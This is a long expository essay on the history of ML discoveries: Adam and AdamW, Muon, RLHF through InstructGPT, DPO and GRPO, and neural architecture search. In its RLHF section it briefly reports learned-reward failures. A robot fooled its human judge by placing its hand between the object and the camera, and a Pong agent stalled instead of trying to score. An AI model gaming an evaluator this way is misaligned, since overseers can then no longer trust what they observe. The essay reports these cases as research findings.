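Recombination, or joining parts that already work, falls between insight and search. The inventor can use the parts' known strengths and weaknesses to choose which ones to join, without needing a new principle. Only a test can show whether the parts work well together. There are also fairly few candidates, since ten known parts form only 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

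### How Adam chooses a step

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, which causes trouble when some weights have much larger gradients than others. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

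Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects for this and then updates the weight $w$:

$$\hat{m}_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat{v}_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \epsilon}.$$

By default, the average of the gradients keeps 90% of its old value at each step ($\beta_1 = 0.9$), and the average of the squares keeps 99.9% ($\beta_2 = 0.999$). The step size $\alpha$ is normally 0.001, while $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. The table shows the first-step calculation for two weights with very different gradients.

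| | Gradient of 0.1 | Gradient of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| $v_1$ | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| $\hat{m}_1$ | 0.1 | 10 |
| $\hat{v}_1$ | 0.01 | 100 |
| Size of step | $0.001 \times 0.1/0.1 = 0.001$ | $0.001 \times 10/10 = 0.001$ |

Both weights move by 0.001. The setting $\alpha$ therefore directly controls how far a weight can move, which makes $\alpha$ easier to choose. Later steps also depend on how consistent the gradients are. If a weight's gradient keeps switching between 1 and −1, $m$ stays close to zero while $v$ stays close to 1, so the weight hardly moves.

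### Momentum, AdaGrad and RMSProp

The average $m$ is a form of momentum, a technique from the 1960s that builds up speed in directions where the gradients agree.

Dividing by the size of past gradients comes from AdaGrad, which John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer published in 2011. AdaGrad divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of the squares of that weight's gradients so far. A weight that matters only for a rare word has a small sum, so it takes a large step when the word appears. But the sum never shrinks. If a weight's gradient is always 1, its 10,000th step is a hundredth the size of its first, which is often too small for training deep networks.

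RMSProp fixes this by replacing the sum with the running average $v$, so that old gradients gradually lose influence. Geoffrey Hinton presented it in lecture slides for an online course in 2012, and *Swing contract pricing* (2023) still cites the slides because there was no paper.

Alex Graves had already used RMSProp with momentum in his 2013 handwriting generator. His version averaged the gradients after dividing them by the root of the running average of their squares. Kingma and Ba averaged the gradients before dividing, and they added a correction for the running averages starting at zero. Without this correction, RMSProp's first step would be about 32 times too large with $\beta_2 = 0.999$. In Kingma and Ba's experiments, leaving it out made training unstable when $\beta_2$ was close to 1.

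The other experiments also supported the combination. On movie reviews, where most words are rare, Adam learned as fast as AdaGrad, and both easily beat gradient descent with momentum. On an image network, AdaGrad fell far behind, while Adam was slightly better than gradient descent with momentum. Adam was useful largely because it did about as well as the better of the older methods on each task, so researchers did not have to know in advance which one to use.

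In 2014 Kingma was a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam with a Google fellowship, and Ba was a graduate student at the University of Toronto. Later versions of the Adam paper also list OpenAI, founded in 2015, as an affiliation. Kingma and Ba ran some of the experiments on the Dutch national research computing system, and said the paper would probably not have existed without support from Google DeepMind.

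### A faulty proof

Kingma and Ba also gave a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. They measured regret, which is the total loss over all steps minus the total loss of the best fixed choice of parameters. According to their theorem, the average regret per step approaches zero.

The theorem is false. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, traced the error to the assumption that a weight's effective learning rate, $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, never rises. The assumption holds for AdaGrad because its sum of squared gradients only grows. In Adam, $v_t$ is a moving average that can fall as a large gradient fades from it, and the effective rate can then rise. An earlier version of their paper won a best paper award at ICLR in 2018, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

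Their counterexample has a single number $x$ between −1 and 1. The loss is $3x$ on every third step and $-x$ on the other two. The total over three steps is $x$, so the best choice is −1. Plain gradient descent moves down by 3 learning rates and then up by 1 twice, so it moves toward −1 overall. Adam with $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$ soon settles into a cycle of moving down by 1.05 learning rates, then up by 0.76 and 0.97. It drifts to +1, the worst choice, because the division shrinks the large gradient much more than the small ones.

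These settings are unusual, but Reddi and colleagues proved that a counterexample exists whenever $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) extended the result to all settings of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and to several newer optimizers. They also point out that the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used settings covered by the earlier proof.

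Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest $v$ so far, so the effective learning rate can't rise when $v$ falls. AMSGrad has better guarantees, but Adam still seems to be more widely used. Heilman and Mohanty report nearly 250,000 citations of the original Adam paper.

Adam probably survived because few people had adopted it for its proof. Kingma and Ba acknowledged that the theorem did not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The counterexample shows that Adam can fail on some sequences of gradients, but not that it often fails in practice, though Reddi and colleagues suspected that milder versions of the problem slow down real training. Still, a researcher who accepted only methods with a valid proof would have rejected Adam, a serious mistake that the cost model counts as a missed discovery.

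### The AdamW correction

Recombination can also create faults that none of the parts has alone. Researchers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to reduce overfitting. In plain gradient descent, they can get the same effect by adding a multiple of the weight, $\lambda w$, to its gradient. Most Adam implementations also added this term to the gradient.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two are not equivalent in Adam. Adam divides the extra term by $\sqrt{v}$ along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less. If two weights both equal 1 and have typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, the weight with the smaller gradient shrinks about 100 times as much. The two researchers, at the University of Freiburg, moved the decay outside the division:

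$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \epsilon} - \alpha\lambda w_{t-1}.$$

Now both weights shrink by the same proportion. This version, AdamW, made Adam competitive with gradient descent with momentum on image classification, where Adam had usually done worse. The correction came almost entirely from the insight that a widely relied-on equivalence did not hold. AdamW became the standard optimizer for language models, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

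### Why rivals struggled to replace it

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Adam. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten whose inventors claimed they train language models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. Hardly any had come into use for large models, although pretraining is so expensive that even a small real gain would be valuable.

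Unequal tuning explains much of this. Several of these papers took their AdamW settings from GPT-3, though their models were much smaller. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A new optimizer that is no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore appear to double training speed.

Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair. Lion, an optimizer found by automated search, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing models partway through training can also mislead, because their ranking may change as the learning rate falls toward the end. Even careful researchers can get a weak baseline. When Sophia's inventors compared their optimizer with AdamW, they tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which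 made the best rate for AdamW look much lower than it normally is.

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers one setting at a time, repeating until no change helped. After this tuning, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) needed to reach the same loss. An earlier benchmark study, from 2021, found that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed gains, and another, from 2023, found that AdamW remained competitive when properly tuned.

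### Muon and the GPT-2 speed contest

Adam's most successful rival so far came from a public contest. In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy released code that trained a small, 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Keller Jordan turned this into a race to reach the same loss, 3.28, on the same hardware. *Modded-NanoGPT*, which holds the contest's public code and records, lets entrants change almost anything except the stream of training and test data. They must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

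The organizers waived that test for purely technical speed-ups, and four records in 2025 probably missed the target by about 0.001. The organizers kept those records because they thought an earlier change by Jordan had caused the misses.

The contest makes weak baselines less likely because each entrant has to beat the previous record, which others have already tried hard to improve. If a better-tuned AdamW could match a new optimizer, someone could take the record by switching back.

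Jordan first cut the time to 31.4 minutes, partly by tuning the learning rate. In October 2024 Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein reduced it to 24.9 minutes with a new optimizer, Muon.

Adam treats each weight separately, but the weights between two layers form a matrix, a grid of numbers. Muon averages the gradients with momentum and then orthogonalizes the resulting matrix, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction. Suppose the averaged gradient is

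$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The update has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Exact orthogonalization would replace both values with 1. Adam's first step similarly turns gradients of 10 and 0.1 into steps of the same size, but Muon works on the directions of a whole matrix rather than on single weights.

The standard way to do this exactly, a singular value decomposition, is too slow to repeat at every training step. Muon uses a shortcut, the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first scales the matrix down, so the two entries become about 1 and 0.01, and then changes each entry $s$ five times by the rule

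$$s \;\to\; 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5.$$

The smaller entry goes from 0.01 to 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and finally 0.70, and the larger one also ends at about 0.70. For other matrices, the same rule applies to the strength of the update in each direction. The results can fall between about 0.7 and 1.1, but Jordan's group found that this imprecision does little harm and that these coefficients need fewer rounds.

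In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report a gain over AdamW of more than 30% in the amount of data needed, with less than 3% extra computing time. Muon handles only the matrices in the hidden layers, so most developers still use AdamW for the rest of the network.

By October 2025 the contest record was 2.35 minutes. A group of Yale students cut it to 81.2 seconds in May 2026 (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026), and in June an effort driven by AI agents reached 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026). Muon accounts for only a small part of this progress, since contestants also changed the architecture, the software and the number format. *modded nanogpt remixed* notes that the best AdamW time, about 31 minutes, comes from an outdated architecture, so the records don't show how much of the later speed depends on Muon.

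### Muon in large models

Jordan first announced Muon on Twitter, and it spread quickly. Within a year, developers had used it on models with up to trillions of weights, according to kexue.fm's *Muon Optimizer Guide*. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 with a variant called MuonClip. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers Moonshot's adjustment to Muon's step size, which lets developers reuse the learning rate and weight decay they had tuned for AdamW. *Gram Newton-Schulz* says Muon is increasingly the optimizer of choice for leading language models and gives GLM-5 as another example.

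Controlled comparisons are less favorable to Muon. Wen and colleagues found that it was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. These speedups are measured in training tokens and leave out Muon's extra computation per step. At 1.2 billion weights and 193 billion training tokens, Muon had no advantage on standard benchmarks, averaging 66.98 against 67.15 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

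Muon's adoption for far larger models suggests this forecast was too pessimistic. The forecast assumed relatively little training data per weight, but the same study found that Muon's advantage over AdamW tended to grow with more data. Adoption is weaker evidence than a matched experiment, however, because developers usually change the data and architecture at the same time. Muon probably helps at scale, though by much less than the factor of 2 some supporters have claimed.

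### The four tests for Adam and Muon

Adam's paper describes few failed versions, so we don't know how many candidates Kingma and Ba tried. They wanted to combine the strengths of AdaGrad, which suited rare features, and RMSProp, which suited changing conditions. That reasoning mostly held up, but in the image network $v$ shrank almost to zero, so the division added little and most of the benefit came from averaging the gradients. Graves had already combined RMSProp with momentum, which was so close to Adam that someone else would probably have found a similar method within a few years.

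Muon involved more search. Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested the Newton–Schulz iteration in a theoretical paper about an older optimizer, Shampoo. Bernstein sent a draft to Jordan's group, which gave them a good reason to try orthogonalization. They found the order of the steps, the form of the polynomial and the number format by experiment, mostly in a similar contest using small photographs. They did not publish how many experiments failed. But the Yale students went through dozens of failed experiments to save 0.6 seconds, so the list of records must leave out many failures.

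Later work only partly supports the theory behind Muon. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* compared Muon with related methods and found that accurate orthogonalization does not fully explain their performance. David Carlson and colleagues had already orthogonalized gradients in 2015, as had Mark Tuddenham and colleagues in 2022, but both groups used slower calculations than Muon's. Tuddenham's group found that well-tuned gradient descent with momentum outperformed their method. Jordan's group applied momentum before orthogonalization, made the calculation fast, and could test each version in minutes.

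## Learning from human feedback and the choice of problem

Adam and Muon came from work on a problem the whole field cared about, how to train networks faster. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came from a question that fewer researchers were asking: how can people train an AI system toward a goal that nobody can write down? The history of RLHF lets us distinguish insight about which problem to work on from insight about how to solve it.

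The model $E = c/p$ covers only the search for a solution. To include the choice of problem, let $V$ be the value of a success, so that the average value of a test is $pV$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one problem is worth 1 and 1 in 5 candidates would solve it, while a harder problem is worth 100 and 1 in 20 candidates would solve it. The average value of a test is then 0.2 on the easier problem and 5 on the harder one, so working on the harder problem is 25 times as productive per test, even though its success rate is four times lower.

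### Teaching by judging, 2008 to 2012

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. Somebody has to supply the reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but it is hard to write a formula for how well an agent has cleaned a table.

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008), at the University of Texas at Austin, had a person watch the agent and signal approval or disapproval. They reasoned that judging a performance takes less skill than demonstrating or programming it. The agent learned to predict these signals and chose the action with the highest predicted approval. Earlier systems had used human approval directly as a reward, but TAMER added a learned model of the person's judgment, which the agent can keep using after the person leaves. In Tetris,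 the agent cleared about 66 lines in its third game, when other learning programs cleared five at most. It got no better after that, while some of the others eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines by learning from the game itself.

A group in Paris came to learning from comparisons through swarm robotics. The goal concerns the whole swarm, so an expert can't write a reward for one robot or show it what to do, but can still tell which of two attempts went better. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) extended their 2011 method, in which the expert compares each new attempt with the best so far. A couple of dozen comparisons were enough for two small simulated problems.

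*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli at Oregon State University, replaced whole attempts with pairs of short clips, which they thought people would find easier to judge. In their tests, a program stood in for the human expert and compared each clip with a policy they had designed by hand.

### The reward model

In June 2017, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind put these parts together with deep neural networks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that they collected feedback much as Wilson had. They described their main contribution as scale. Three processes run at the same time:

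1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person sees two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices and supplies the reward for the first process.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score. If the scores add up to $r_A$ for clip A and $r_B$ for clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

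$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

With $r_A = 3$ and $r_B = 2$, this is $20.1/(20.1 + 7.4) \approx 0.73$, so a gap of 1 means a 73% chance. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same result, because only the gap matters. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, and chess ratings work on the same principle.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31, and gradient descent widens the gap between the two scores, with a gradient of size 0.27. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent narrows the gap, with a gradient of size 0.73. Choices that the reward model gave a low probability therefore change it more. To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random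 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted probability of A from 73% to 71%.

### Backflips, Atari and the safety motive

On simulated robots, training on 700 human comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned most of the seven games to some extent, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded the agent for getting closer to other cars before it had learned to pass them.

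Both sets of tasks came with a reward, so they didn't need human feedback, but the backflip did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant.

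Learned rewards had their own failures. When people gave feedback only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to keep the ball in play forever without trying to score. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it.

The researchers cared about such failures because their motive was safety. After a PhD in learning theory, Christiano went to OpenAI to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (Filan, 2021). Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), writing for DeepMind's safety team in *Learning through human feedback*, argued that even a slightly wrong goal could lead to dangerous behavior. Christiano has recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments.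 The experiments were meant to change their minds, and their low cost helped. An Atari run needed about $25 of computing and, at the US minimum wage, $36 of labor.

Knox, Akrour and Wilson had worked on nearly the same technical problem, but their methods were for people who wanted to teach a particular robot or program. Someone worried about future AI systems has a reason to keep scaling a method up, because it has to work on the most capable systems available.

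### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Christiano tried the method on an LSTM language model in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Two years later OpenAI had GPT-2, a Transformer pretrained on web text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a version with 774 million weights in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations of a story, people preferred its vivid descriptions to the original model's 86% of the time.

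Without some restraint, a language model can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, a technique they took from earlier work on dialogue and music:

$$R = r - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model assigns to a text $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is the original model's. If training has made a text ten times as likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the reward falls by 0.23.

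Training worked less well for summaries. After learning from 60,000 human choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked this, possibly because copying made accuracy easy to check, but the researchers often disagreed with them about which summary was best.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of this by training the labelers more carefully, answering their questions in a shared chat room, and using larger models. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the advantage came from writing longer summaries.

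In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied the method to general requests from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked the resulting models' outputs. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model against it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Labelers preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

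This comparison exaggerates the contribution of reinforcement learning, because the original GPT-3 had no training in following instructions and InstructGPT had also been trained to imitate the example answers. But the largest InstructGPT model won 73% of comparisons against a baseline trained only on such examples. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

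### Why the idea had to wait for pretraining

Human choices carry very little information. A choice among four texts provides at most two bits, so the 5,000 choices used to train GPT-2 to write descriptions provided no more than 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a network English, but it can be enough to select one style from the many that a pretrained model can already produce. The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, so it does not have to learn English from the labels either.

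InstructGPT is some evidence for this explanation. It followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, though both were rare in its feedback data, so those abilities must have come mostly from pretraining. The failed LSTM prototype is also consistent with the explanation, but one unpublished prototype could have failed for many reasons.

Pretraining also made the problem more valuable to solve. A model that could barely write a paragraph had little commercial use, however well it followed instructions, but GPT-3 had paying customers who wanted it to do what they asked.

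How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success is disputed. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter called RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that ChatGPT was easier for the public to use, that people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that imitating good conversations would have worked about as well. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained on highly rated outputs and the other with RLHF. Christiano judged the difference real but modest, though the comparison is inconclusive because the two models may have had different training data.

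### Simpler methods and checkable answers

RLHF with PPO is cumbersome. Stiennon and colleagues needed four models: the one being trained, a frozen copy for the penalty, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward to expect. Later researchers looked for parts they could remove.

A group at Stanford removed the reward model and the reinforcement learning in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their starting point was a known result: the policy that maximizes reward minus Ziegler's penalty is the original model with each text's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

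$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

The preference formula depends only on the difference in reward between two answers, so the constant, which is the same for every answer to a given prompt, cancels. Developers can then train the language model directly on people's choices. With $\beta = 1$, if training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B, the difference is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and the implied chance of preferring A is 80%. The method matched or beat PPO in the group's experiments with almost no tuning. It is one of the clearest cases of insight about a solution, because it came from a derivation that led to one particular loss.

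DeepSeek removed the value model. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model answers each question several times, and the average reward of those answers serves as the baseline. The usual form also divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer a score of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so training makes the correct one more likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights from 82.9% to 88.2% on school mathematics and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025)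 attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model.

For mathematics and programming, developers can also replace human judgments with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It kept the RLHF procedure, including PPO, but replaced the reward model with a checking function. The principle was old, and the Tülu team credited earlier work that had used it for mathematics. The method brings back the hand-written reward that Christiano and colleagues had wanted to avoid, for tasks where writing one is easy.

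According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), much of the work on language models had moved from pretraining to post-training by 2026. Training on checkable answers is now a leading method for mathematics and code, though *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that it can make models less likely to say they don't know and worse at following instructions. This training does not replace human preferences where no program can check the answer, and the Tülu team used both. Refining these methods looks more like search. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites ten follow-up papers on GRPO alone. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a newer method that humans invented, has been used to test AI agents.

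### The four tests for solution and problem

The 2017 solution, like Adam, was a well-reasoned combination of known parts. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, but neither was consistently ahead in the Atari games. Some details came from trial and error, and not all of them helped. The group showed people the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and in some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

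Many groups could evidently have found the solution. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) had presented another successor to TAMER five months earlier, and Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summarizer on human ratings at about the same time as Ziegler's team.

The choice of problem shows more individual taste. Christiano had written about the approach by 2015, well before the experiments, and was already planning to move to language models when RLHF had worked only on games and simulated robots. The reason for the choice has partly held up. Human feedback did make language models do more of what people wanted, but these results can't show whether it would control systems whose work people can't judge.

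It is harder to say how long the field would have taken without this group. The commenter who credited RLHF with ChatGPT's success pointed out that Anthropic was the only other leading lab that had built its own version by then, and its staff included many of the same people. Christiano thought others would have adopted RLHF anyway as models improved. Both can be right if the safety researchers' choice of problem brought RLHF forward by a few years.

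## Discovery by automated search, 2016 to 2025

In automated search, people choose the problem, define the possible candidates and decide how to score them. A program then proposes and tests candidates. This is the closest the field has come to pure search. Researchers have used it since 2016 to look for network designs, optimizers and other training techniques.

### A network that designs networks

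The layers of an image network contain filters, small grids of weights that slide over the picture. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, had one neural network, the controller, choose the filters for another:

1. The controller, a small LSTM, describes a network one choice at a time. For each layer it picks a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and the earlier layers that supply the input.
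2. A GPU trains that network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, going through them 50 times.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images and cubes it to get a reward. Cubing widens the gaps near the top, so accuracies of 90% and 92% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.78.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller. If the reward is above the running average, the choices behind it become more likely. If it is below, they become less likely.

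The filter choices alone allow 64 versions of each layer, or about $10^{27}$ versions of a 15-layer network. Zoph and Le tested 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports a duration of three to four weeks, which comes to roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days.

Zoph and Le's final network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design, but people had helped a lot. The search itself reached 4.47%, and Zoph and Le lowered that to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. They also supplied batch normalization and skip connections as ready-made parts. Removing the skip connections from one network the search had found raised its error from 5.50% to 7.97%. When the search also had to choose each filter's stride (how far it moves at a time), its best network did worse, with an error of 6.01%, even though the larger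 search space contained every network in the smaller one.

Zoph and Le also searched a space of about $6 \times 10^{16}$ recurrent designs for a language task. They tested up to 15,000 and found one with a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous best of 66.0 (lower is better). By 2019, an ordinary LSTM with better protection against overfitting had reached 57.3.

### Random search as a rival

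It was unclear how much the controller contributed, because later papers compared their search methods with very weak versions of random search. One tested a single random network, and another tested 8 on the language task and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar (2019) ran a fairer comparison in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. Using about as much compute as a leading method, they tested over 300 random networks on the language task and over 700 on CIFAR-10, dropping the weaker ones early in training.

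They also combined random search with weight sharing, a shortcut from earlier work. One large network contains every candidate. For each batch of examples, the program picks a random candidate and trains only the weights that candidate uses. It can then score thousands of candidates with the shared weights, without training each one. On the language task, this cut the average time per candidate from half a day on a GPU to 12 seconds, a factor of 3,600.

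The table compares both versions with DARTS, a leading method that blends all the options and adjusts the blend by gradient descent.

| Search method | Perplexity on the language task | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |

A second run of random search with shared weights did worse on the language task, at 56.5, so its lead over DARTS there could easily be luck. Random search still did almost as well as DARTS, which is a much more complicated method.

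This suggests that the results came mostly from the design of the search space, and that the search algorithm added little. The designers had filled the space with parts known to be useful, so even a random choice was likely to work well. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) say in *AutoML-Zero* that researchers had built such spaces to be "dense with good solutions". In the cost model $E = c/p$, the designers supplied a high hit rate $p$, and weight sharing lowered the cost $c$.

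Reinforcement learning did outperform random search in other tests. Google's *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) compared the two at equal compute on CIFAR-10, and the best network found by reinforcement learning was more accurate by over one percentage point. Zoph and Le had also found an advantage over random search. But those random searches did not use early stopping or shared weights to evaluate more candidates. On the language task, a human-designed LSTM variant with a perplexity of 54.4 beat every method in the table.

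### Swish and its human predecessor

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, applied the method to a much smaller part of a network, the simple function that each neuron applies to its sum. The usual choice was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Their program built alternatives from a list of 25 functions of one number, such as squares and sines, and 10 ways of combining two numbers. A single combination gives $25 \times 25 \times 10 = 6{,}250$ possibilities, few enough to test them all. Chaining several together gives around $10^{12}$, so the team searched those with a controller like Zoph and Le's.

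The program tested each function by training a small 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Simple functions did best, and the winner was one the team named Swish:

$$\text{Swish}(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, Swish turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27, while ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised the accuracy of two ImageNet networks by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points. Swish was easier to find than $10^{12}$ possibilities would suggest, because one of the ten ways of combining two numbers was $\sigma(x_1) \cdot x_2$. The program only had to substitute $\beta x$ for $x_1$ and $x$ for $x_2$.

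People had also proposed the function before automated search found it. In February 2017, eight months before the Swish paper, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya introduced $x\,\sigma(x)$ under the name SiLU in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. They chose it because the expression appears in the energy formula of an older type of network that had worked well in their earlier studies. They tested it on Tetris and Atari games, where few people working on image or language models would have looked for a new activation function.

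Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledged that Swish with $\beta = 1$ is the same function. Letting the network learn $\beta$ made little difference in their CIFAR-10 tests. On one network, the fixed version scored 94.7% and the learned version 94.5%. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function found by automated search, but credits Elfwing and colleagues with the $\beta = 1$ case.

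A third group, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), derived a similar function in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* by averaging over a form of dropout in which smaller inputs are more likely to become zero. A good approximation to it is $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$, which is Swish with $\beta = 1.702$. The current version of the paper also discusses SiLU, but that discussion may have been added in a revision after 2016. Either way, two groups reached this family of functions by reasoning at about the time automated search found it.

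### Evolving the Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a better Transformer. The algorithm keeps a population of designs, copies one of the best, changes parts of the copy at random, tests it, and removes a weak design to make room.

The main difficulty was testing candidates. Fully training one on English-to-German translation took ten hours on a TPU, Google's own AI chip. The team tried using less data or stopping early, but neither predicted the final results well enough. Instead, it gave every candidate a short training run and continued only with those that beat the average. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed the first comparison, which reduced the total training by almost three-quarters. Even so, *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the search's cost at up to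 $150,000, compared with about $1,250 for a later method that got slightly better results in three of four runs.

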